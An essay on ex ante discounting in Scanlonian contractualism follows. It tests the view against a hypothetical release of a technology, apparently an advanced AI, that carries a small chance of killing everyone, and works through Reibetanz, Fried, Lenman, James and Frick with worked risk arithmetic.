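# Ex ante discounting of small catastrophic risks in contractualist ethics

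## The question, and how a risk becomes a complaint

Ex ante discounting is a way of weighing risks within contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists judge an act by asking whether the person who does it could justify it to each affected person individually. Most acts carry only a chance of harm, so contractualists need a rule for how strongly someone may object to a chance. On the ex ante ("before the event") view, the strength of an objection is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A small enough chance of disaster therefore gives each person only a weak objection. Philosophers developed this rule for everyday risks such as traffic, air travel and vaccines, and a disaster that would kill everyone at once is a harder test of it.

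In a case called Release, the makers of a technology that is ready for use can release it or withhold it. Releasing it would benefit each of the eight billion people now alive, but with probability p it would kill them all. If the makers withhold it, everyone's life goes on as before. If p is one in a million, the expected number of deaths from release is 8,000. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes this calculation for an AI system with that chance of killing everyone, and calls the result "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Häggström still declines to treat the figure as decisive, because decision theorists dispute the practice of multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss.

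Each of the eight billion people individually faces only a one-in-a-million chance of death and is almost certain to benefit. If the benefit is large enough, each of them might sensibly want the release. Would that make the release permissible?

### Justification to each person

Scanlon gave an early statement of the theory in the 1982 essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*. The theory holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. The people in this thought experiment all want to find principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject, and they ask what grounds anyone would have for rejecting a principle.

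The word "reject" matters because, as Scanlon points out, unusually self-sacrificing people might reasonably accept severe hardship for the general good without making it unreasonable for others to refuse. Even if many people volunteered for the gamble in Release, someone who declined it could still reasonably object.

A person cannot reasonably refuse a burden if every other principle would impose a much heavier one on someone else. A complaint is one person's objection to an option, measured by what that person stands to lose under it compared with the alternative. Only individuals have complaints, so nobody may object on behalf of a group or on the ground that the world as a whole would be worse. Personal quirks also count for little. Contractualists look for the reasons that anyone in a certain position would normally have, such as wanting to avoid death or injury. Endörfer (2025), in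 *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, calls these positions "standpoints".

Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, presents contractualism as an account of one part of morality, what people owe to each other, and allows that other values lie outside it. Some of what would be bad about the end of humanity may also lie outside it.

### Why complaints do not add up

Scanlon's best-known example is Transmitter Room. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment lies across his arm, his hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, a rescuer would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. Waiting until the match ends would prolong his pain but would not worsen his injury.

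A contractualist compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's. Jones suffers an hour of shocks if the rescuer waits, while each viewer misses fifteen minutes of football if the rescuer acts now. Jones has the stronger complaint, whether a thousand people are watching or a billion. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, has to add up the harms, and with enough viewers the annoyance will outweigh the pain. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, finds it clear that nobody should leave Jones to suffer. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, writing during that summer's tournament, doubted that commonly held convictions favour Jones, though perhaps he wasn't entirely serious.

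The refusal to add rests on what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. Someone can sensibly endure a bad hour at the dentist to gain years without toothache, because the same person suffers and benefits. But nobody in a television audience undergoes a million disappointments, and Jones gets nothing in return for his shocks. The criticism is that utilitarians reason as if everyone's benefits and burdens belonged to a single being.

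Ex ante discounting uses the part of this thought that concerns a single life, and gets much of its appeal from it. If Release is a good gamble for each person, then each person's possible loss is weighed against their own likely gain, and nobody seems to bear a loss for someone else's benefit.

Refusing to add complaints together can conflict with common moral judgments. In a case of John Taurek's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. All six have the same complaint against being left to drown, so comparing their complaints one by one produces a tie. That seems to recommend tossing a coin, yet most people think the lifeguard should go to the five. Some contractualists reply that one of the five cancels out the lone swimmer and the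 other four then break the tie, since a coin toss would treat those four as though they were not there. Others favour partial aggregation, which lets complaints add up when each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing complaint.

### Before the outcome or after it

The harm to Jones is certain, but most harms are not, and contractualists disagree about how to treat uncertain ones. Suppose Bob lives in a large city and benefits from cars nearly every day. They take him to work, carry him out of town at weekends and bring goods to the shops he uses. One morning, while he is walking his dog, a sober and careful driver kills him through bad luck.

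On the ex post view, complaints depend on how people fare in the outcomes an act may produce, whoever those people turn out to be. With millions of drivers on the road, somebody is bound to die as Bob did, and that person's complaint is far stronger than any commuter's complaint about the inconvenience if driving were forbidden. Contractualists therefore seem committed to forbidding driving and many other useful things that large populations do.

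The ex ante view bases complaints on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Bob's prospects in a city with cars were good. Rüger (2018), a critic of the view, states its rule in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*: the complaint a person would have against suffering the harm for certain is discounted by the unlikelihood that the harm occurs. Bob's complaint in advance is therefore his complaint against certain death multiplied by a tiny probability, and his own benefits from driving outweigh it.

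The labels are slightly misleading, because people apply the ex post view before they know who will die. Endörfer explains that its defenders consider the outcome they expect and ask how badly someone will fare in it. Steuwer finds the usual contrast between prospects and outcomes unhelpful, since both views have to guide people who do not yet know the outcome. The views differ over whose complaint counts. On the ex ante view it is that of Bob, a resident with a small risk, and on the ex post view it is that of "whoever the cars will kill", a description that somebody is almost certain to fit. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, notes that philosophers have found problems with both answers, and Scanlon, who took the ex post side in 1998, has since moved away from it.

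### The arithmetic of Release

Let h stand for what a person loses if the catastrophe happens, and b for what the same person gains if it does not. Measure both against life without the technology and in the same unit; years of good life will do. Release gives the person b with probability 1 − p and takes away h with probability p, so the expected change is (1 − p)b − ph. Release is in that person's interest when

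(1 − p)b > ph,

which is the same as saying that p is smaller than b/(b + h).

For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million risk of death carries an expected loss of a millionth of 40 years, or about 21 minutes. Any benefit worth noticeably more than that makes the gamble a good one. At a 1% risk, the required gain rises to about 148 days.

| Probability of catastrophe | Gain needed by a person with 40 years left | Expected deaths among eight billion |
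|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 21 minutes | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35 hours | 800,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 148 days | 80 million |
| 1 in 10 | 4 years and 5 months | 800 million |

The 21 minutes per person and the 8,000 deaths amount to the same total loss. Eight billion people losing 21 minutes each lose about 320,000 years in total, and so do 8,000 people losing 40 years each. So as long as everyone has the same stakes, adding up expected benefits across the world gives the same verdict on Release as checking them person by person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this convergence as a problem for ex ante contractualists, who want a theory distinct from utilitarianism.

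The two methods can give different verdicts when people have different amounts at stake. If p is still 1% and the technology is worth 100 days to everyone who survives it, a young person with 65 years left has an expected loss of about 138 days, while an old person with 8 years left has an expected gain of about 70. If the old outnumber the young by three to one, the total favours release. But when complaints are compared one against one, the young person's complaint against release is nearly twice as strong as the old person's complaint against withholding, so even a contractualist who discounts by improbability should reject release.

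Häggström gives a more everyday example. A taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and the formula gives the same answer. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, saving five minutes is about 40,000 times too small a benefit to justify the risk. But the formula also implies that the driver should jump once the risk drops below about one in 4.2 million. That may be right, since people do accept small risks of death to save time.

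Multiplying a harm by its probability is different from ignoring small probabilities. For someone with 40 years left, a one-in-a-million risk of death amounts to an expected loss of about 21 minutes, so a benefit worth 20 minutes would not justify it. A rule that treated so small a risk as zero would let any benefit justify it.

The p in Release is an epistemic probability, which is how likely the catastrophe is given what people know. Steuwer distinguishes this from objective chance, which is how likely something is in the world itself. A device might be certain to fail because of an undiscovered flaw, yet its makers could still have good grounds for putting p at one in a million. The formula also counts only what happens to the person concerned. It leaves out people not yet born and the deaths of that person's children.

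### Who benefits, who dies together, who creates the risk

Release as it stands benefits everyone, but many real risks don't. Jeb, for example, is an Amish farmer who never flies, lives beneath a busy flight path, and may one day be hit by debris from an aircraft. For him b is zero, so any probability of harm above zero fails the test. Endörfer concentrates on cases like this, in which one group gets the benefits and another bears only risk. Johann Frick, a leading defender of the ex ante view, describes such cases as "competitive at the ex ante stage".

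The ex ante view does not give Jeb a veto, however. If we add to Release a hermit who has 40 years left to live and no use for the technology, the hermit's complaint against a one-in-a-million risk is worth 21 minutes. Someone who would gain a single day from the technology has a complaint against withholding it worth nearly the whole day, and that complaint wins. But the comparison with a trade-off inside one life no longer applies, because the hermit bears the risk only for other people's benefit. A defender of the ex ante view could reply that people like Jeb do benefit from everyone's freedom to pursue their own way of life, even when it puts small risks on others. That reply is more plausible for air travel than for a risk of killing everybody.

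Whether people's fates are linked also matters. Endörfer supposes that ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of injury from debris. If those risks are independent, we should expect about ten injuries, and the chance that nobody is hurt is roughly one in 22,000. In Release at the same p, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's prospects are the same under either pattern, so a pure ex ante view gives no reason to distinguish them.

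An ex post view treats the two cases differently, because there will almost certainly be a victim under the flight paths whose complaint needs an answer, and in Release there almost certainly will not be. Endörfer holds that the ex post view becomes stricter than the ex ante view only once harm is foreseeable, and sets that threshold at a risk of roughly one in n for each of n people. Endörfer equates this with a near-certainty that somebody suffers, but Steuwer calculates that if forty million Californians each run an independent one-in-forty-million risk, the chance of at least one death is only 63%. Oddly, wherever the threshold is set, the view that many philosophers dismiss as too strict about aeroplanes may give weaker grounds for objecting to a small risk of killing everyone.

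Finally, someone may create a risk or fail to remove one, and Rüger mentions both as the sources of most harm. The makers in Release create a risk, while a government that doesn't build an asteroid defence could expose the same people to the same p by doing nothing. To include both kinds of risk in the calculation, let q be the chance that, without the technology, everyone dies from some danger it would remove. Releasing the technology is then in a person's interest when (1 − p)b + qh > ph. If q is greater than p, this holds even when the technology brings no other benefit.

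The formula ph does not account for how a death comes about, and contractualists have reason to want it to. They allow people to object to how others treat them as well as to what they lose, which is how they explain why torture wrongs a person but an equally painful lightning strike does not. Scanlon suggested in 1998 that people might be unable to reject a principle on which the value of saving others does not justify killing someone. If so, a person could have a stronger complaint against a company that creates a one-in-a-million risk of death than against one that neglects to remove an equal risk, and ph would understate the complaint against the first company.

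## Scanlon's refusal to discount, 1998 to 2012

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon refused to give a complaint less weight because the harm was unlikely. He wrote that people's grounds for rejecting a principle are the burdens it places on those who experience them, and that we should not discount these grounds by "the probability that there will be anyone who actually does so". To judge a principle that permits a risky activity, he started from the standpoint of someone the activity seriously injures.

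For Scanlon, the likelihood of harm instead helps determine how much care people must take. He thought a principle that forbade every act with some chance of hurting someone would be "too confining", because it would leave people very little they could do. People can demand only reasonable precautions of each other. As the legal scholar Barbara Fried explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), going ahead with conduct that is sure to injure someone seriously is close to conclusive evidence of too little care, whereas conduct that merely might injure someone is permissible with reasonable precautions.

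Scanlon applied this to a variant of Transmitter Room. Suppose a broadcaster wants to build new transmission towers to improve reception. On a project of that size, some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Scanlon allows the towers if the builders take adequate precautions, even though he does not allow anyone to leave Jones in pain for the viewers' sake. The builders fail to prevent some accidents, whereas someone who leaves Jones on the floor withholds help from a person who needs it. Builders also may not take less care just because more people will benefit. They owe workers on a public bridge the same level of safety as workers on a house for one family.

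### Why he refused

One of Scanlon's reasons for refusing to discount goes back to his 1982 essay. Some philosophers and economists, including John Harsanyi, had asked what principles a self-interested person would choose with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. Such a person would pick whatever made people best off on average, even if a few did terribly. Scanlon answered that those few could reasonably reject the principle if there was another under which nobody would do nearly as badly. Ex ante contractualists assume people know who they are, so they don't need Harsanyi's imaginary equal chance. But where everyone faces the same risks, discounting leads to the same choice Harsanyi's self-interested person would make.

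Scanlon's other reason, as Suikkanen explains it, came from a rule for medical research under which the authorities pick a tiny minority at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. Suppose the experiments kill one person in a million and the discoveries give everyone else an extra month of life. In advance, a person with 40 years left gives up an expected 21 minutes of life for a month. Nobody has an ex ante complaint that could defeat the rule, yet it is plainly wrong. If complaints are not discounted by probability, a conscript's death outweighs anyone else's loss of a month, and the conscript can reject the rule.

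That is a good objection to discounting in every case, but the example differs from accidents in two ways. The experimenters harm people deliberately, and by the time they do so everyone knows who the victims are. Someone could condemn the experiments on either ground and still discount the risk of a plane crash. The makers in Release don't aim at anyone's death, and they don't know who the victims would be.

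Read strictly, Scanlon's 1998 position makes Release very hard to justify. Each person's complaint against release is the full h, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million, and the complaint against withholding is b. For a person with 40 years left, the complaint against release would therefore be stronger unless the technology offered more than 40 further years. The makers would have to argue that they took reasonable care and that a rule against such releases would be too confining.

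### Knowing that someone will be hurt

Sophia Reibetanz developed the ex post view in *Contractualism and Aggregation*, also in 1998, with a case about an unexploded mine. The mine is in a field near a village, and a hundred labourers are about to till the field. One of them is certain to hit the mine, but they will work too far apart for it to injure anyone else. Only you can operate a device that would clear it. The weather is bad and you are weak, so going out will give you pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

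Suppose the pneumonia counts as 1 and the injury as 10. If the labourers discount the injury by its probability, each has a complaint of 10 × 1/100, or 0.1, against your staying in bed. Your complaint against going out is 1, so you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks this is clearly wrong. You know that somebody will be maimed, and not knowing who is no reason to give that person's injury less weight. The complaint therefore counts as 10, and you have to go out.

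The argument depends on someone being certain to suffer harm, even if we don't know who. Where harm is only possible, there may be no such person, and Reibetanz is willing to multiply the complaint by the probability of harm. Here Reibetanz departs from Scanlon, who refused to discount a complaint even by the chance that nobody would suffer.

In Release, the risk is one in a million, so the makers have every reason to expect that nobody will die. On Reibetanz's version, each person's complaint is therefore ph, the same as on the ex ante view. The argument gives full weight to one unknown labourer's complaint, but values the objection of each possible victim of human extinction at 21 minutes.

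Steuwer doubts that certainty can matter so much. Suppose a coin toss will benefit one of two people and harm the other. Someone is bound to lose, so the loser's complaint counts in full. But if the coin could also land on its edge and harm nobody, harm is no longer guaranteed, and both people's complaints suddenly shrink. The same can happen in the minefield. If there is a 1% chance that the mine is a dud, no labourer is certain to be hurt, and each complaint is worth 10 × 0.99/100, or about 0.1. A 1% reduction in the danger has reduced the strongest complaint by about 99%.

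Later ex post contractualists, including Michael Otsuka, avoid the jump by discounting only for the chance that nobody is hurt, which would put the labourer's complaint at 9.9. This is a sensible solution for the minefield, but it makes no difference to Release, because when everyone lives or dies together, the chance that somebody dies and the chance that any particular person dies are both p.

### The case of air travel

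Many of the risks people live with meet Reibetanz's condition, which led to the best-known objection to the ex post view. Ashford (2003) argued in *The demandingness of Scanlon’s contractualism* that the theory requires far more of people than its supporters had hoped. As the world is now, it requires them to do about as much for people in need as utilitarianism does. A plausible utilitarianism would require much less in a different state of the world, but Ashford thinks contractualism would remain "exceedingly demanding" in any state that people could practically bring about. Ashford was also an early critic of the theory's implications for useful activities that are sure to kill someone, such as aviation.

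In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, crashing aircraft and falling debris kill about 20 people on the ground over a generation. If the deaths are independent, the chance that nobody dies is around two in a billion, so we know that there will be victims. A typical victim loses 40 years of life. If the country grounded its aircraft, some people would rarely see their families and others would have to change careers, but hardly anyone would suffer a loss as great as 40 years of life. An ex post contractualist who compares complaints one by one has to ground the aircraft, however many people want to fly. An ex ante contractualist instead considers each resident's one in five million risk of being killed, which is an expected loss of about four minutes of life and matters less than one decent holiday.

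Better maintenance wouldn't help the ex post contractualist much. If it cut the expected deaths from 20 to 5, the chance of at least one death would still be over 99%, and that victim's complaint would be as strong as before. The comparison of the strongest complaints would therefore come out the same, even though fifteen fewer people would be expected to die.

A contractualist might answer that grounding aircraft could kill people too, for instance by putting more travellers on the roads. Somebody would then die either way, the strongest complaints would tie, and contractualists could break the tie by counting the people affected. Fried points out that death is the worst possible result of almost any activity, however unlikely. If a remote possibility of death is enough for a tie, nearly every case is a tie, and contractualists end up counting heads as utilitarians do, but with an extra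 step.

Scanlon considered air travel in 1998 and concluded that a ban would be too confining. Fried objects that he stops comparing individual complaints as soon as the comparison gives an answer he doesn't like. Scanlon's position has some merit, because he judges principles by what it would be like to live under them, and he stresses in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that a principle's burdens can add up over a single person's life. A ban on all conduct that might kill someone would rule out driving and most building as well as flying, and it might burden each person heavily. This is an argument against a general ban, but a ban on flying alone would burden most people much less than losing their lives would.

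The makers' defence is also weak in Release if the rule covers only one technology, because people have lived without it so far and would lose only b by continuing to do so. A rule against every technology with any conceivable chance of catastrophe would be far more confining, since it might stop most innovation. The strength of the defence therefore depends on how broadly one frames the principle.

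### Precautions against harm to each person

In *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), James Lenman tried to say more about what people can demand. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. Lenman thinks the driver's conduct must be justifiable to the parents even after the accident, but they have to allow for what the driver could have known beforehand. If he took proper care, they should conclude that he was not morally at fault. An airline could defend itself in the same way to everyone under a flight path, because it takes reasonable precautions to protect each of them, including the person whom debris eventually kills.

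Two cases from Frances Kamm show the limits of this defence. In one, a town lets its ambulances speed because this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. In the other, the town commits itself in advance to stopping drivers from braking for a pedestrian when the five patients would die if they braked. Both policies might improve everyone's chances of survival. Kamm accepts the speeding and rejects the commitment, and Lenman agrees. Under the commitment, nobody takes reasonable precautions against harming a pedestrian who is in front of the ambulance. Lenman holds that if a policy is unacceptable to anyone at some time, it is plausibly not acceptable at any time.

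This test also rules out the forced medical experiments, because the conscripts can object when the experimenters come to take them. Lenman can therefore agree with Scanlon about the experiments without having to prohibit all air travel.

Fried doubts that the parents' point of view helps in judging the lorry case. If the parents may blame the driver only for what was unreasonable given what he knew, their judgment is really ex ante. If they may sometimes blame him for more than that, bad luck can make his conduct wrong, and a driver can't use a rule that depends on luck to decide what to do.

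Lenman holds governments to a stricter standard than individual drivers because a government imposes small risks on so many people that some harm becomes actuarially certain. Fried replies that the same driving is equally dangerous whether we describe it as one trip with a tiny risk or as millions of trips with a few deaths. It would be strange if 40 miles an hour were acceptable under one description and only 25 under the other. Lenman's reason for strictness also doesn't apply to Release, where everyone shares one risk and the size of the population never makes harm certain.

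The makers in Release could tell each person that they had taken reasonable precautions against that person's death. If the technology began to go wrong while they could still switch it off, leaving it on would be like refusing to brake. If nobody could stop it after release, the makers would need their whole justification before releasing it.

### A risk that no precaution removes

Both Scanlon and Lenman rely on the idea of reasonable precautions. Fried tests this idea with the example of a city planning a sports stadium. Each year 100,000 spectators would each get $100 worth of enjoyment, or $10 million in total. Construction puts passers-by at risk, and the city has to decide how much to spend on protecting them.

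| Spending on safety | Expected deaths | Cost of each further life saved |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4 | |
| $10 million | 2 | $4.5 million |
| $50 billion | 1 | About $50 billion |

No amount of money brings the expected deaths to zero. If reasonable care means doing anything that would save another life, the city has to spend $50 billion, about the value of 5,000 years of the spectators' enjoyment, and the stadium will never be built. If the city may stop at $10 million because saving the next life would cost too much, it has traded a life against money and other people's pleasure, just as a utilitarian would. Fried lists several ways philosophers describe the duty of care, such as not being negligent or giving people their due, and finds none that clearly sets a different level of spending.

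Scanlon's remark about the bridge and the house doesn't set one either. A utilitarian decides how much to spend on safety by comparing the cost of each further precaution with the lives it would save. The size of the project's benefit affects whether to build. Once the project is going ahead, a utilitarian has no more reason than Scanlon to protect the bridge workers less.

The only precaution that would save the last passer-by is not to build, which Fried treats as the far end of the range of possible precautions. People who call a risk unavoidable usually assume that the project will go ahead. The passer-by may be objecting to the project itself, and showing that the builders were careful doesn't answer that objection.

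Suppose the makers in Release spend ten years on testing, bring p down from 5% to 1%, and can find nothing more to fix. Nobody could accuse them of carelessness. But for a person with 40 years left, a 1% risk is worth taking only for a gain of at least 148 days. If the technology offers 100 days, release is a bad gamble for that person. If the same work had brought p down to one in a million, release would have been a very good gamble. The makers took equal care in both cases, but the remaining risk differs in size relative to the benefit.

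So if no precaution can remove a risk, reasonable care can permit it only with a further argument that the remaining risk is small enough. A contractualist could propose a fixed ceiling on p, the probability of harm, but would then have to explain why people should accept that ceiling and not a lower one. The obvious way to do so is to compare the benefit with the harm multiplied by its probability, but Scanlon had refused to make that calculation.

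### Fried's dilemma

Fried concludes that contractualists face two bad options. If they judge principles by outcomes, almost any useful activity will have a victim who can veto it, a result that John Broome called "moral gridlock". If they judge by prospects, people who face similar risks will each favour whatever does best on average, so contractualists would reach much the same verdicts as the aggregation they wanted to avoid, though from a different starting point.

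Reibetanz's compromise, which gives full weight to harms that are certain to occur and discounts the rest, would avoid gridlock. Fried thinks it concedes nearly everything to the utilitarians, because almost no harm is certain outside philosophers' examples. Even a loaded gun held to someone's head may misfire. Contractualists would refuse to aggregate only in a handful of cases about trapped technicians and runaway trolleys, and would treat ordinary risks as utilitarians do.

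Fried thinks the minefield puzzle comes from asking people for their agreement too late. Suppose we ask all 101 people in the story before anyone knows who will have the device, when each is equally likely to be any of them. Each person's expected loss is 1/101 under a duty to clear the mine and 10/101 under permission to stay in bed. Everyone prefers the duty, so discounting gives the right answer if it is done early enough. Contractualists may feel that this hides facts about themselves that people are entitled to use. Fried replies that a person who doesn't yet know how things will turn out is still the same person, with all her own preferences.

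Release fits one side of the dilemma better than the other. The threat of gridlock comes from activities that are sure to kill somebody, but release at one in a million is very unlikely to kill anyone, so only Scanlon's strict version forbids it. The other side applies because discounting and adding up lead to the same conclusion about Release when everyone has the same stakes. Fried accepts that their conclusions can differ in other cases, but regards those as exceptions. Aaron James answered the dilemma in the same year from the ex ante side, and Johann Frick later gave that side its fullest defence.

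Scanlon has since given up another assumption behind the gridlock, that each person's reason for rejecting a principle should be weighed against only the single strongest reason on the other side. He now thinks many people's reasons can together make it unreasonable for one person to object, provided those reasons are relevant to the decision. Jones's claim still prevails, because a stranger's brief enjoyment of a football match isn't relevant when someone is in great pain. Air travellers might have a stronger case than football fans, though Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few large ones. This change doesn't settle Release, where the same eight billion people stand to gain and to lose, because counting them all doesn't determine whether to multiply h by p.

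### Scanlon's change of mind

Scanlon had already changed his position on that question in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013). The exchange was about his account of responsibility, on which a person who had a good enough opportunity to avoid a harm may have no valid complaint about suffering it. Alex Voorhoeve had used an example to object to the account, and Stemplowska had proposed a response. Scanlon argued that the example raised a problem about how contractualism takes risk into account.

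Suikkanen reads the reply as endorsing the ex ante view, and according to Rüger, Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article with changing his mind. If the risk in Release is one in a million, discounting by that probability reduces the complaint of someone with 40 years left to live from 40 years to 21 minutes.

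## The case for judging risks in advance, 2012 to 2015

Other contractualists were already working out how to judge risks in advance when Scanlon changed his mind. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, Aaron James (2012) takes the ex ante side of Fried's dilemma, which could turn into cost-benefit analysis. James accepts that officials cannot avoid adding up costs and benefits across people, and tries to draw a principled line between the "good aggregation" needed in public life and the "bad aggregation" of utilitarianism.

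### Good and bad aggregation

Suppose a transport department ranks road schemes by total benefit minus total cost. For a utilitarian, the size of the total makes the choice right. James thinks the department may use such a rule only if people generally gain from it, judged in advance, and nobody has a reasonable complaint against the risks it exposes them to. People can have such a complaint even when they gain. Workers may gain overall from taking a dangerous job, but James thinks they can still demand steady improvements in safety where these are reasonably affordable. Likewise, if p in Release is one in a million and the makers could cheaply reduce it to one in ten million, people could object to the release as it stands, even though it is a good gamble for each of them.

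James also has an answer to Fried's puzzle about how the same speed could be acceptable for one trip and too fast for millions. What a principle requires of people depends on what they are in a position to know. Someone who drives to the shop within the rules need not consider the tiny chance of killing somebody on the way. A traffic authority, which can see the pattern over thousands of trips, may have reason to change the rules. This answer seems right as far as it goes, since the driver and the authority are making different decisions.

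James treats the forced medical experiments that worried Scanlon similarly. James thinks their wrongness has little to do with the odds and depends instead on how people's interest in controlling their own bodies weighs against the lives the research might save. James suggests that this interest may leave the competing reasons with no weight at all. An ex ante contractualist can therefore condemn the experiments however small each person's chance of being conscripted. It is less clear whether the makers in Release violate the same interest. They seize nobody, but they expose everyone's body to danger without asking, as drivers do every day.

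James treats Reibetanz's minefield case as an easy rescue, in which a labourer's one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting the mine does not reduce their claim to help. So one can judge principles by what people can know in advance without always multiplying a person's complaint by their probability of harm. Johann Frick does discount complaints in this way, and his is the version of the ex ante view that most later writers discuss.

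### Three vaccines

Frick defended the view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). The paper's best-known case is Mass Vaccination, which Rüger retells. In this case, a virus will kill a million children if nobody acts, and the authorities can produce only one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The children's fates are independent of each other.
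- Vaccine 3 lets 999,000 children survive unharmed. It is certain to fail for the other 1,000, who have a particular genotype and whom the authorities can already identify.

To compare the vaccines, Rüger assigns each outcome a utility, which measures how good it is for the person concerned. Life in full health has a utility of 10, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0. A child's expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is 8 under Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0, or 9.99, under Vaccine 2.

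The same numbers give the strength of each child's complaint when the authorities compare the vaccines two at a time.

| Vaccines compared | Strongest ex ante complaints | Better option on the ex ante view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.99 against Vaccine 1, none against Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 against Vaccine 1, 8 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.01 against Vaccine 2, 9.99 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 2 |

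An ex post contractualist ranks the vaccines differently. Vaccine 2 will kill nobody directly, but it will fail for about 1,000 of the million children, and the chance that it works for all of them is negligible. Some child will therefore lose far more under Vaccine 2 than any child loses under Vaccine 1. The same is true of Vaccine 3, so an ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1 and is probably indifferent between the other two.

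Frick thinks this overlooks the position of the 1,000 children with the genotype. Under Vaccine 2, "we know that someone will die", whereas under Vaccine 3, "there is someone whom we know will die". The authorities can tell every child that Vaccine 2 offers an excellent chance of survival, but they can say nothing comparable to a child who is certain to die under Vaccine 3. Rüger later challenged this distinction with cases in which particular people are doomed but nobody knows who they are.

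Mass Vaccination also shows that ex ante contractualists sometimes disagree with utilitarians. Vaccines 2 and 3 produce the same expected total, 9.99 million, compared with 8 million for Vaccine 1. A utilitarian would be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3 and would prefer either to Vaccine 1. Frick ranks Vaccine 3 last because its whole burden would fall on 1,000 identifiable children.

### From one child to a million

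Frick's main argument for choosing Vaccine 2 starts with a single child. Suppose the virus threatens only Ann, and her guardian, who cares only about what is best for her, has to choose between Vaccines 1 and 2. The guardian should choose Vaccine 2, because it gives Ann an expected utility of 9.99 instead of 8. Nobody else's interests are involved, so it is hard to see what the decision could depend on besides Ann's own good.

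If a second child faces the same odds and possible outcomes, a guardian concerned only with that child would also choose Vaccine 2, and so would the guardians of all the others. Mass Vaccination then amounts to a million single-child gambles. If the authorities choose Vaccine 2, they can tell each child, including those who later die, that they did what was best for that child given what they knew. They could not say this to any child if they chose Vaccine 1. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but goes on to reject it.

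Frick generalizes this to the ex ante Pareto principle: if one option has higher expected utility for every person than every other option, we should choose it. Economists usually defend such principles on the grounds that it would be odd to override a preference everyone shares. Frick instead argues that only the option that is best for each person is justifiable to each person.

The argument does not depend on the exact utilities when the risk is as low as 0.1%. Vaccine 2 is the better choice for Ann as long as life with a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99. But the same reasoning can justify much larger risks. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 2 remains the better choice for Ann until its chance of failure reaches 20%. At 19%, her expected utility would be 8.1, and around 190,000 children would die so that the rest could keep the use of both legs. Many people who accept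 the original case would be reluctant to accept that. They could plausibly reply that 8 is too low a figure for life with a paralysed leg, and raising it to 9.8 would lower the limit to 2%. If they accept the figure of 8, though, they have to find something wrong with one of the argument's steps.

### Carrying the argument over to Release

Releasing the technology can give each person the same choice that Ann faces between Vaccines 1 and 2. Suppose the lives of all eight billion people are now at level 8, and the technology would raise them to 10 or, with probability p, kill everyone. The makers could tell each person that release was in that person's interest. With a benefit this large, the argument would support release even at a 19% chance of catastrophe, which is 1.52 billion expected deaths.

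To get from Ann to that conclusion, a defender of release needs several premises:

1. Release improves the prospects of everyone it affects, including people like the hermit and anyone not yet born who has a complaint.
2. The makers' estimate of p is a fair one to use on everyone's behalf.
3. Someone acting purely for one person's sake should choose whatever has the highest expected utility for that person, even if it adds a chance of death.
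4. A gamble that is justifiable to one person alone stays justifiable to that person when billions of others are exposed to it, whether or not they would all die together.
5. The makers may take the gamble on behalf of people who could decide for themselves.
6. No other option, such as waiting, would be better for anyone.
7. No moral reason apart from individual complaints counts decisively against release.

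Most of these assumptions are easy to grant in Mass Vaccination. The case stipulates its probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them. According to Rüger, Frick takes them all to be epistemic and argues that it makes no moral difference whether the outcome is objectively undetermined. That fits Release, where p is also epistemic, but it leaves open whose estimate to trust. The makers of a new technology may know the most about it but also have reasons to underestimate its dangers.

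The people in the two cases also start from different positions. The children will all die if the authorities do nothing, they are too young to choose, and every available vaccine either harms them or puts them at risk. In Release, everyone's life goes on as before if the makers do nothing, and most of the people at risk are adults who could say whether they agree. Picking the better of two treatments for a dying child is different from exposing a healthy adult to a gamble, even a favourable one. Frick's argument shows that the adult would have good reason to agree, but a further argument is needed to show that the makers may go ahead without asking.

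The sixth premise, about other options, is easy to overlook. Suppose p is one in 10,000 today, and another year of testing would reduce it to one in 100,000. Suppose also that the technology is worth one good day for every year a person has it. Someone with 40 years left would gain about 40 days from immediate release, against an expected loss of 35 hours, so release now is far better than never. But waiting a year would be better still, because that person would avoid about 31.5 hours of expected loss and give up only one day of benefit.

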